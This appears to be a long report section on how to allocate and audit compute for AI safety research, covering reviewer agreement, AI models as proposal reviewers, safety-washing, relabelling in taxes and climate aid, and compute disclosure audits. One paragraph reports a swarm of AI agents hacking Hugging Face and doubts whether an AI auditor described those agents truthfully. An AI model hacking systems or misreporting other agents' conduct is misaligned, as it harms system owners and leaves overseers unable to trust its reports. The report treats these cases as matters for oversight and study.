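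The first two questions need a written answer, and the other four need a tick. The self-checking team would have to tick the third and fourth questions, because mathematics is a standard capabilities task and reasoning is on the list of general goals. It would probably have to tick the last two as well. Its best defence would be to explain, in its answer to the first question, that false statements fell by more than the mathematics gain alone would predict.

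Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer settles whether a project reduces risk. The warning is needed because the list of general goals is so long that a strict reader could find almost any machine-learning project on it. Their advice on truthfulness would also help the self-checking team. Truthfulness can mean accuracy, calibration or honesty, and only accuracy is plainly a general capability. A team that trained its model to express uncertainty, or to report what it believes, would have a clearer case for eligibility than one that trained it to get more answers right.

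Their worked examples show how people fill in the form. One is for a paper on adversarial training, which makes models harder to fool by training them on deliberately misleading inputs. The method seems unlikely to advance capabilities, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training more expensive, but the answer to the second question includes an admission that related research had improved language models. Another example is for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether agents behave morally. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the researchers had made a widely used software library generate text more efficiently, and they admitted that this contributed to capabilities research. The third is for a method of detecting unusual inputs, and this method might conceivably lead to more efficient training.

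In all three cases, the written answers describe a way the work could improve capabilities, but the box for general goals is unticked. The explanations are reasonable. The one for Jiminy Cricket, for example, is that other tools already gave similar speed-ups. But researchers will usually find a reasonable explanation for their own project, and applicants who want compute have more reason to look for one. The written answers are therefore more useful to a reviewer than the ticks, because they contain specific claims that someone can check.

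Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend that researchers test a new method on both a safety measure and an ordinary measure of ability, such as accuracy at recognising images, and aim to improve the ratio of safety to capability. In their hypothetical example, two attempts to improve model A's safety score produce models B and C. Both are safer than A, but only C is more capable in other ways, so its overall effect on risk is unclear.

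An allocator can require both measurements, but their ratio is hard to interpret. For the self-checking pilot, dividing the 6-point fall in false statements by the 8-point gain in mathematics gives 0.75, which is meaningless by itself because points on the two tests aren't equivalent. A harder mathematics test might have shown a gain of only 3 points and a ratio of 2. Comparing the project with other methods on the same two tests would be more informative.

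A project can look bad on the questionnaire if it makes models more capable, and also if it makes them less capable. Besides the question about spillover, another asks whether the approach trades off strongly against general ability or economic value, because companies under competitive pressure may not use a method that makes their models worse. Adversarial training gets a tick on that question. The spillover answer bears on whether a project is eligible, and the tradeoff answer on whether anyone will adopt the result. A reviewer who added up ticks would confuse the two.

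Hendrycks and Mazeika would also object to part of the Thinking Machines test, which is how directly a proposal addresses important safety problems. Accidents in complex systems often have many indirect causes, such as poor monitoring, commercial pressure or a weak safety culture. Researchers who must show a direct link between their work and a particular failure will tend not to study those causes. The questionnaire therefore has a separate question about "diffuse" effects. This lets reviewers consider indirect research fairly, but it also helps applicants with weak cases, who can claim that nearly any project improves safety culture. An allocator could accept an indirect argument but ask the applicant to name each step in it.

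### Whether someone else would pay

Another test is whether the work would happen without the allocation. Some funders already apply versions of this test. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, asks about commercial interest. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for companies than for other applicants in a call for proposals that covered better ways to evaluate AI capabilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika assess a problem by three factors: how important it is, how neglected it is and how much progress extra resources would bring. They expect a problem to be neglected if it concerns values that markets ignore, demands skills that few researchers have, mainly affects the far future or doesn't seem respectable. In 2022 they scored research on honest AI three out of three for neglect, and research on adversarial robustness and transparency one each.

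They expected these scores to change, so an allocator that uses the test has to keep them current. Interpretability, which falls under transparency, now attracts commercial companies such as Goodfire, while the MASK results suggest that honesty still doesn't improve with scale. The test can also give the wrong answer for an individual project. A field can have plenty of work on small models and almost none on large ones, because only companies can afford the experiments. Dedicated compute is meant to fill that gap, so reviewers should ask who else would run the particular experiment, as well as who else works in the field.

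### How often experts agree

All these questions call for judgement, and people who know the field well can answer them differently. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this disagreement. They wanted to know whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, and first had to establish how well people do it.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellows, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 new ones on similar questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who scored it separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then take any two proposals and check whether researchers from different pairs preferred the same one.

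Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Afterwards, they agreed 68 percent of the time when the first researcher reported strong confidence, but those cases made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons at that stage. Across all levels of confidence, agreement fell to 49 percent after the discussions, so discussion alone wasn't enough to improve it.

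Baig and colleagues built the test only from confident judgements in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher than the other. This left 92 pairs, on which they put human agreement at 77 percent. Those pairs were clear cases, so an allocator shouldn't expect the same level of agreement from reviewers of an ordinary pile of applications.

The transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers had disagreed.

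| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One person had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One person didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear whether the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

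An allocator can fairly easily reduce the disagreements caused by misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work, which make up 32 percent of the total. Clearer forms, more reading time or a short conversation would help with all three. Each researcher in the study spent 90 minutes on 15 proposals and another hour discussing them, which is only about 10 minutes per proposal. Different expectations about how a technique will behave are harder to resolve, and they matter most for spillover, because a forecast of spillover is itself an expectation about how a technique will behave.

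In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared pairs of proposals, one written by a model and one derived from a published paper. All three agreed on only 5 to 12 percent of the pairs, while three people choosing at random between "first", "second" and "equal" would all agree about 11 percent of the time.

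Individual reviewers did better in *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), where their rankings of proposals had a Kendall's tau of 0.57 with a panel's average ranking. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a single reviewer therefore agreed with the panel on about 78 percent of pairs. A panel's average is steadier than one person's opinion, which may explain part of the difference from the 53 percent in TASTE.

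Participants in the TASTE study compared the quality of safety research proposals and didn't have to decide whether a proposal counted as safety research. Eligibility is probably easier to agree on than quality under a rule by topic, where reviewers check a subject against a list. Under a rule by effect, it could be just as hard, because reviewers have to predict what an untried method will do.

### AI models as reviewers

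AI models would so far be poor substitutes for expert reviewers, though an allocator with hundreds of applications to read in a week might want their help. In the TASTE study, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the 92 pairs. The other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The study is small, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points for each model, but it provides little evidence that models that are good at other work are also good at this task.

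Baig and colleagues found two faults that an allocator could test for. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When they removed the question, models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs affected. A model that favors close answers to a prompt would be a bad judge of eligibility, because applicants can copy the wording of a call for proposals.

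Readers of *TASTE* on LessWrong questioned its comparison of models with people, because the researchers had discussed their scores with a colleague and the models had not. One of the study's authors agreed that it would be fairer to compare the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. The study is itself a mixed case, because its benchmark could also advance capabilities. Another reader thought Anthropic might use it to train models with better research judgement of every kind. The author replied that this was uncertain, that the benchmark was small, and that safety researchers would probably get more use out of the method than capabilities researchers.

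A model's instructions also affect which mistakes it makes. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could spot proposals that experts considered unsound. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, approved every sound proposal but caught only 5.4 percent of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6 percent but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. An allocator that screened applications with such a model would shift the balance between false inclusions and false exclusions whenever it edited the prompt, perhaps without realising it.

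Training models on scientists' preferences may help. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers trained a fairly small model this way, and in biology it matched the scientists' preferences on 69 percent of pairs for novelty and 62 percent for feasibility. But a model that learns from reviewers can also learn their habits. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of past judgements, the models often just looked for the techniques that a particular researcher liked.

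### What happens when reviewers are right 80 percent of the time

Even good reviewers can admit many ineligible projects. Suppose an allocator receives 100 applications, of which 30 are eligible, and its reviewers judge both eligible and ineligible projects correctly 80 percent of the time. They admit 24 of the 30 eligible projects and 14 of the 70 ineligible ones, so about 37 percent of the 38 awards go to ineligible projects.

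In general, if *p* is the share of applications that are eligible and *r* is the share that reviewers judge correctly:

ineligible share of awards = (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]

The share of awards made by mistake depends as much on the mix of applications as on the reviewers. If 80 of the 100 applications were eligible, the same reviewers would admit 64 eligible projects and 4 ineligible ones, so 6 percent of awards would be mistakes. If only 10 were eligible, 69 percent of awards would be mistakes. CAIS improves its mix by accepting new outside users only from among Schmidt Sciences' grantees. An allocator that encourages doubtful applicants, as AISI did, needs more accurate reviewers to keep the same error rate.

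A second review can help, depending on how the allocator combines the verdicts. The figures below are averages, calculated on the assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Eligible projects admitted | Ineligible projects admitted | Ineligible share of awards | Eligible projects rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 24 | 14 | 37% | 6 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 19.2 | 2.8 | 13% | 10.8 |
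| Two reviewers, either can approve | 28.8 | 25.2 | 47% | 1.2 |
| Majority of three | 26.9 | 7.3 | 21% | 3.1 |

Requiring two approvals removes four-fifths of the false inclusions but nearly doubles the false exclusions. It adds few reviews, since the second reviewer reads only the 38 applications that the first approved. A majority of three is the only rule in the table that reduces both kinds of mistake. If the allocator calls in the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, this rule takes about 232 reviews, compared with 138 for requiring two approvals.

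In practice, reviewers' mistakes aren't independent, because the same application can mislead all of them. If the self-checking team leaves out its mathematics score, a second reviewer will miss it for the same reason as the first. Suppose half of each reviewer's mistakes come from applications that would fool any reviewer. Requiring two approvals then lets in 7.8 ineligible projects on average instead of 2.8, and they make up 27 percent of awards instead of 13. A direct question about capabilities would help more than a third reviewer, because it would give all the reviewers information they lacked.

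The figure of 80 percent is an assumption, but an allocator can get a rough idea of its reviewers' accuracy by having two of them judge the same applications separately. If each is right with probability *r* and their mistakes are independent, they will agree with this frequency:

agreement = *r*² + (1 − *r*)²

By this formula, reviewers who are right 80 percent of the time would agree 68 percent of the time, the same rate TASTE found for confident judgements after discussion. The 53 percent agreement before discussion would correspond to reviewers who are right about 62 percent of the time. Such reviewers would give 59 percent of the awards in the example to ineligible projects. These conversions are only suggestive, since TASTE measured preferences. Shared mistakes also raise agreement, so the formula overstates the accuracy of reviewers with the same blind spots.

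A better check would use cases with known outcomes. An allocator could rewrite finished projects as proposals, including some whose spillover became obvious later, and mix them in with the real applications. Reviewers would have to be unfamiliar with the original papers, which would be hard to ensure for famous ones such as the work on induction heads.

### Conflicts of interest and unfamiliar ideas

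Some errors come from reviewers' interests. The partners in the Alignment Project include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and AISI lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. It also offers some teams venture capital to turn alignment research into commercial products. A company might prefer a project that would improve its own models, or mark down one that could embarrass it. An investor has a reason to prefer a method that customers will pay for. Both can be biased in good faith, because someone who would benefit from a capability gain can easily see it as evidence of a strong project.

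Barring companies from the process would exclude staff who often know whether a technique is already in use and whether a company would do the work anyway, which outsiders can only guess. An allocator could ask company experts these factual questions and leave the scoring to people without a stake in the result. Applicants may still worry about showing unpublished ideas to competitors. The NAIRR Pilot, where staff from several participating sites read the proposals, told applicants to leave out proprietary information.

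Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field. All ten reviewers in the TASTE study came from one fellowship programme or one research centre, and the 93 original proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and AISI. Many of the people best able to judge a proposal will have worked with the applicant or be competing with them. An allocator that excluded all of them might have to rely on reviewers who don't know the subject.

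Reviewers also know who is applying. AISI asks for past outputs and links to professional profiles, and Thinking Machines asks for CVs. Reviewers need this information to judge whether a team can deliver, but it shouldn't affect whether they count the project as safety research, unless eligibility is defined by aim. An allocator could have reviewers decide eligibility from an anonymous description and show them the names afterwards. This would also help newcomers, whom AISI says it welcomes though one of its criteria rewards a track record.

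Eligible projects that use unfamiliar methods are more likely to be rejected than the averages indicate. Suppose that 20 of the 30 eligible projects in the example use familiar methods and 10 don't, and that each reviewer recognises 90 percent of the familiar ones and 60 percent of the others. A single reviewer still admits 24 eligible projects, 18 familiar and 6 unfamiliar, so the overall accuracy is the same as before. If two reviewers must both approve, they admit an average of 16.2 familiar projects and 3.6 unfamiliar ones. Adding the second reviewer therefore reduces admissions by 10 percent for familiar projects and 40 percent for unfamiliar ones.

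If either reviewer can approve a project, 8.4 of the 10 unfamiliar projects get in, along with 25 ineligible ones. That might be acceptable for small awards, where a mistake wastes a few thousand dollars of compute. For an award of a million GPU hours, an allocator would do better to require two approvals and, when reviewers disagree about an unfamiliar method, to fund a small pilot that measures both safety and capability before deciding on the rest of the award.

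## Safety-washing and the checks against it

Reviewers rely largely on what applicants write, and applicants have a reason to call their work safety research because they want compute. "Safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. Adam Scholl proposed the term in a 2022 forum post, *Safetywashing*, although one reader remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018.

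Scholl's example was a start-up that wanted to train models to operate all software with a programming interface, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He guessed that the project would make AI less safe, but had not spoken to anyone at the company. He also thought that greenwashing often does some good. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment slightly, and some of the hotels sincerely care about it. A safety-washed project may likewise improve safety a little while still misleading the allocator about what its compute is supporting.

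Ren and colleagues gave the same title, *Safetywashing*, to their 2024 study of safety benchmarks that track general capability. Such a benchmark can mislead people even when nobody exaggerates.

### How capability work gets a safety label

Some applicants deliberately relabel their work as safety research. The rival team that only wanted to win mathematics competitions could copy the self-checking team's application word for word, and reviewers could not tell its real aim from the code, data or pilot results.

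Others sincerely overstate the benefit. A commenter on Scholl's post admitted to something similar in AI policy. They had left a well-paid job for a traineeship at the European Parliament because it looked like a contribution to AI safety, but had only a strained account of how the work would make AI safer. They thought most people they had met in the field were making the same kind of mistake. Sincere applicants are harder to spot than dishonest ones because they will defend their claims in an interview with conviction. The threat of a penalty doesn't deter them either, since they don't think they are doing anything wrong.

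A project can also drift away from safety research after the award. Suppose the self-checking team gets its 200,000 GPU hours and finds after two months that the rate of false statements has stopped falling, while the mathematics score keeps rising. The team shifts its effort to mathematics because that work is still producing results, and by the end it has used 140,000 of the hours there. Each decision was reasonable and the application was accurate when written, so no review of the application could have prevented this false inclusion.

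There is almost no direct evidence of how often any of this happens, so any estimate of the percentage of compute applications that are safety-washed would be a guess. No allocator appears to have published a count of applications that presented capability work as safety work, or a comparison of what applicants proposed with what they ran. Even the paper on text embeddings from the CAIS cluster could be a relabelled project, a side project or the result of drift.

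### Signs in an application

A reviewer can cross out every sentence about safety in a proposal and see which experiments would change. In a study of whether monitors catch a deceptive model, almost no experiments would be left. In the self-checking proposal, the team would lose its reason to count false statements, but the training, which uses nearly all the compute, would stay the same. The reviewer could then ask what the team would do differently because safety is the goal. A good answer might be that the team will keep a version of the method only if it reduces false statements by more than the gain in mathematics predicts.

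The budget and milestones are also worth checking. If 95 percent of the hours go to training a stronger model and 5 percent to testing whether it is safer, the team will learn a lot about capability and little about safety. Milestones that consist only of capability scores are a similar warning sign, as is a safety benefit that depends on a later project nobody has planned. A reviewer can also look up how the team describes the same work to others, such as investors or readers of its papers.

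These signs will raise false alarms. The research on induction heads would fail the crossing-out exercise, because a scientist who was only curious about language models could have run the same experiments. Much basic research would fail for the same reason. Reviewers who see a sign should therefore question the applicant, and reject the proposal only if the answer is poor.

Whether a questionnaire can get honest answers is debatable. In the discussion of *Safetywashing*, Hendrycks recommended his questionnaire on existential risk as a remedy. One reader compared it to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline so they can do what they already planned, and feared it would increase safety-washing by pushing researchers with nothing to say about safety to say something. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that people exploit vague talk more easily than specific written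 claims, which they can't adjust to suit each audience. He was less worried about requiring the questionnaire only from people who wanted safety funding or claimed a safety benefit.

For a compute allocator, the reply seems right, since every applicant claims a safety benefit anyway. But the form helps only if somebody reads the answers critically, and a reviewer with 10 minutes per proposal may not.

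### Relabelling in taxes and aid

Other fields have better records. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a Chinese programme that cut a firm's income tax rate to 15 percent if it spent enough on research and development (R&D). The standard rate from 2008 was 25 percent. To qualify, large firms had to spend 3 percent of sales on R&D, medium-sized firms 4 percent and small firms 6 percent.

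The lower rate applied to all of a firm's profits. A large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and R&D spending of 29 million could save 10 million in tax by reporting another 1 million in R&D.

The economists used tax records from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year. In 2011 an unusually large number of firms reported R&D just above the threshold for their size, but firms did not cluster in this way at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms had low tax rates until 2008 and began to cluster only after losing them. These patterns are strong evidence that firms were responding to the tax cut.

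Chen and colleagues tested whether the extra research was real by checking whether firms had relabeled other expenses as R&D. Chinese accounting rules count R&D as an administrative expense, along with items such as business travel and office equipment. If firms were relabeling these costs, their other administrative expenses should drop sharply at the threshold, and they did. Among large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D they had to report. Sales showed no similar change at the threshold.

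Chen and colleagues modelled how firms choose between doing more research and relabelling other costs, and estimated that 24.2 percent of reported R&D was relabelled. They acknowledge that some of the drop in other expenses could have innocent causes. A firm might have moved money from administration to research, or started counting research it had previously missed.

A company that must use a minimum share of its compute for safety faces the same kind of threshold, and an auditor could look for the same pattern. If the safety share rises to just above the minimum, general research falls by the same amount, and the staff and code stay the same, the most likely explanation is relabelling. There are too few leading AI companies to repeat the statistical test for clusters, but an auditor can compare neighbouring categories within a single company.

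Firms had to apply for the Chinese programme and undergo a special audit, so inspectors could concentrate on relatively few of them. Under a tax credit open to every firm, inspectors would have less time for each one, so relabelling would be less risky. By the same reasoning, an allocator's checks are more effective when it examines its largest awards closely than when it glances at all of them.

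Climate aid is more like a company's pledge than an application for compute, because the label helps governments show that they have kept a promise. Rich countries have promised new money to help poorer ones deal with climate change, and most report on that promise using the labels they give their own aid projects.

Bayramoglu, Neumann-Noel and Dequet (2023), in *Are international climate aid really climate-related?*, checked 63,195 projects from 2002 to 2018 that donors had labelled climate-relevant, searching the project records by computer and coding some by hand. They found that 48.6 percent had nothing to do with climate.

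That figure depends on the method. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that collects the data, had objected to earlier studies of this kind, which put the error at 60 to 70 percent. A keyword search can miss relevant projects described in other words, some published descriptions are extremely short, and a simple count gives a project worth a few thousand dollars the same weight as one worth $100 million. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017) record these objections in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*. But after rechecking all 5,200 projects that donors had labelled for 2012 as helping countries adapt to climate change, they still judged the labels almost entirely unreliable, which they blame on the lack of independent quality control.

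The OECD's strictest climate label, "principal", resembles the crossing-out exercise. It applies only if the donor would not have funded the project, or designed it that way, without the climate objective. A looser label, "significant", covers projects that the donor adjusted to help with climate but that have other main aims.

*Assessing Australia's allocation of climate adaptation aid* (Wood and Leng, 2025) found that the share of Australian aid projects labelled as adaptation rose rapidly from 2019, while the total aid budget did not. Most of the growth came under the looser label, "significant". Some were existing projects that Australia had not previously described as adaptation. Before 2019, projects in countries more vulnerable to climate change were more likely to get the "significant" label, and afterwards they were less likely to. The relabelling therefore also made it harder to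 see whether aid was reaching the places that needed it.

Some of these changes may be genuine. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, says relabelling explains much of a recent rise in aid for cutting emissions, but that donors may have redesigned some projects to suit climate goals. An allocator that creates a second, looser category for mixed projects should still expect most of the growth to happen there. Counting only a share of each mixed project doesn't solve this problem, since many donors already do so for the looser label and the share they count ranges from 0 to 100 percent.

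These studies are relevant to compute because they show that many organisations, including governments that publish their records, stretch a definition when they benefit from it. Their figures do not predict a rate of relabelling for compute. The estimate was about a quarter for Chinese firms that faced an audit and about half for aid donors that faced none, but the studies define and measure relabelling too differently for the gap to show the effect of audits.

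### Checks during an award

In the first round of the Alignment Project, AISI planned to pay grantees monthly in arrears, once they had submitted reports against agreed milestones. If a project went wrong, AISI could stop paying after losing about a month's funding. It could also hold check-in meetings, and it would review a final report to see whether the team had met all the agreed outcomes.

An allocator can't wait for results before providing compute, because the team needs the compute to produce them, but it can release the hours in instalments. The self-checking team might get 50,000 hours at a time, and the allocator would review both the truthfulness and the mathematics results before releasing the next batch.

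Milestones are better for detecting a team that does too little work than one that does different work from what it proposed. The self-checking team could deliver every promised result on truthfulness and still spend most of its hours on mathematics. AISI requires shortlisted applicants to declare any change between the first form and the full proposal that affects their eligibility. An allocator could extend that requirement through the end of the award, so that a team has to report a change of direction when it happens.

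Job records can reveal a change that the team didn't report. An allocator with its own cluster can log the user, time, code and data for every job, then compare the totals with the plan. In the example of drift, 140,000 hours on mathematics data would stand out. An allocator that gives out cloud credits depends on the cloud provider's records, which may show little more than how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Even full logs don't show why somebody ran a job, so someone who understands the project still has to interpret them.

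Nobody can interpret every log, so the allocator needs to pick some projects for a closer look. If it picks only those that seem suspicious, it will mostly find teams that write bad reports. It can also reach teams whose reports are good by picking projects at random, with larger awards more likely to be chosen.

An outside auditor can do the closer look when the allocator has a stake in the answer, but a thorough investigation is expensive. In 2026 the evaluator METR investigated a swarm of AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. METR used AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000 on model credits, which would pay for an Anthropic safety fellow's compute for more than two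 years. It still had doubts about whether its AI was describing the other agents truthfully.

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that METR's credits came from OpenAI, and that METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to let it process more text per minute. An auditor that needs a company's money and permission to do its job is in a weak position to criticise that company. Stan also reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification could establish that an auditor is competent, but someone would still have to pay for the auditor's work.

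The last check is loss of access. Suppose an allocator examines one project in ten, and its examiners recognise relabelled work half the time. A dishonest team then has a 5 percent chance of being caught, so the penalty must be 20 times what the team stands to gain to make cheating unprofitable. The rest of one award will rarely be worth that much. Exclusion from several programmes for some years might be a large enough penalty, but it would do equally serious harm to a team that an examiner had misjudged. A penalty that heavy needs clear evidence of deception and a right of appeal.

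Taking away all of a team's remaining compute hours as soon as it reports a change of direction would be the wrong response to drift, because other teams would learn not to report changes. The allocator could instead let the team finish its current experiment and then apply again, or refer it to a general programme such as NAIRR.

### Auditing a company's own figures

A company that discloses how it divides its compute is the applicant, the allocator and the record-keeper. Dean and Larsen propose four steps to make such disclosures believable.

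The first check is logging, which covers customers' use of models as well as research jobs. For a job that runs a finished model, the log would include the account, the amount of text and normally the full transcript, except for users whose text the company has agreed not to store. An entry for a monitoring system would identify the jobs it monitored.

The second step is classification. The company would first convert chip hours into a common unit, because an hour on a new chip can do far more work than an hour on an old one. If a new chip does twice the work, 100 hours on new chips for capabilities and 100 on old ones for safety is a split of 67 to 33 percent, not 50 to 50. The company would estimate idle compute separately, including spare chips and new racks it hadn't started using. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else.

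Publication comes third. Besides the percentages, the company would publish its method, its conversion ratios, an estimate of its error rate and any discrepancy that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe the random sample of about 30 exempt projects, weighted by compute. If a share *f* of the exempt compute really went to capabilities, the chance that the 30 include at least one such project is roughly:

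chance = 1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰

| Share of exempt compute that is really capabilities work | Chance that 30 projects include some |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 96% |

A sample of 30 is therefore good for detecting large-scale relabelling but poor for detecting small amounts. The chances of detection are lower in practice because readers have to recognise a capabilities project from the company's own description. If readers recognised half of these projects, the chance in the last row would fall to 79 percent. Frequent disclosures would help, since each one needs a new sample.

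Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry legal penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect legal liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures themselves, to be sure they aren't lying.

Without the fourth step, verification by an outside auditor, readers would have little evidence for judging developers' claims. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims about AI models in public documents from 12 developers and could directly verify only 21 percent of them from the information released with them. The other claims may well be true, but outsiders have to take them on trust.

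Lifland says the auditor has to confirm both that the company used the compute in its records as it claims and that it isn't using other compute that the records leave out. Dean and Larsen worry most about the same two things, capability work in the wrong category and work on compute outside the records. They point out that both can happen without anyone planning to deceive, if staff under pressure to meet a target keep resolving doubtful cases in the company's favour. Executives might also lie, or employees might hide work from their own leadership. One remedy is to have the company state explicitly that it isn't doing these things, which makes it harder to claim a misunderstanding later. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify some compute figures if the penalties were harsh, though it would still prefer auditors with the access of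 a privileged employee.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to get around it. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even during a slowdown, but nobody has built such a system, and they say they are "not very confident" in any given detail of the proposal.

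If the estimate means 6 percent of a company's total compute, an audit that accurate could verify a large cut in capabilities research, but not a pledge to raise safety research from 4 percent to 8. A company that reported using 20 percent for capabilities might really be using 26. By Tadepalli's formula, with research labour unchanged, its progress would be about 13 percent faster than the disclosure implied, which would weaken a cap without making it useless. But in Dean and Larsen's example, research outside capabilities uses only 4 percent of total compute before the slowdown and 11 percent after it. An error of 6 points could account for all of the first figure and more than half of the second.

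### What the checks cost

Reports take about as long to write for a small project as for a large one. The Alignment Project's awards typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, so the same monthly report takes 20 times as much time per pound received for the smallest award as for the largest. Payment in arrears also requires a team to cover its salaries until the money arrives, which a university can usually do but a new nonprofit may not be able to. In the Chinese tax programme, about 80 percent of the small firms that might have raised their R&D to the threshold in 2011 did not, compared with about half of the large ones. One reason may be that the long certification process wasn't worth the trouble for a small firm. An allocator could ask for one short report on awards below some size and require logs and audits only for larger ones.

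Confidentiality is a bigger problem for companies. Descriptions of 30 randomly chosen projects could reveal what a company is working on, and an auditor who reads the logs will see unreleased methods and possibly customers' text. The company could show the auditor full descriptions and publish shorter ones, but then the public has to trust the auditor. Academic teams have a milder version of this problem, because a detailed progress report can reveal an idea before they publish it.

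Badly designed checks can also discourage safety work. If a company has to justify every hour of testing a model for dangerous behaviour, or those hours count towards a legal limit, it has a reason to test less. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) call for accounting rules that leave fewer opportunities for gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risks responsibly. These goals conflict whenever an exemption that protects honest testing also lets others pass off capability work as testing.

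Newcomers are the most likely to fail a check by accident. AISI invites applications from researchers who may never have considered alignment before, and they won't know which phrases reviewers expect. Economists who study how incentives shape behaviour might write a proposal that barely mentions AI safety, and crossing out the few sentences that mention it would leave the mathematics unchanged. By contrast, a practised applicant with a capabilities project would use all the expected phrases. The OECD's complaint about keyword searches also applies, since the absence of a word doesn't prove that a project is irrelevant. Before rejecting a proposal for suspected safety-washing, a reviewer could call the applicant for 15 minutes and ask which result would persuade the team that its method doesn't make AI safer.
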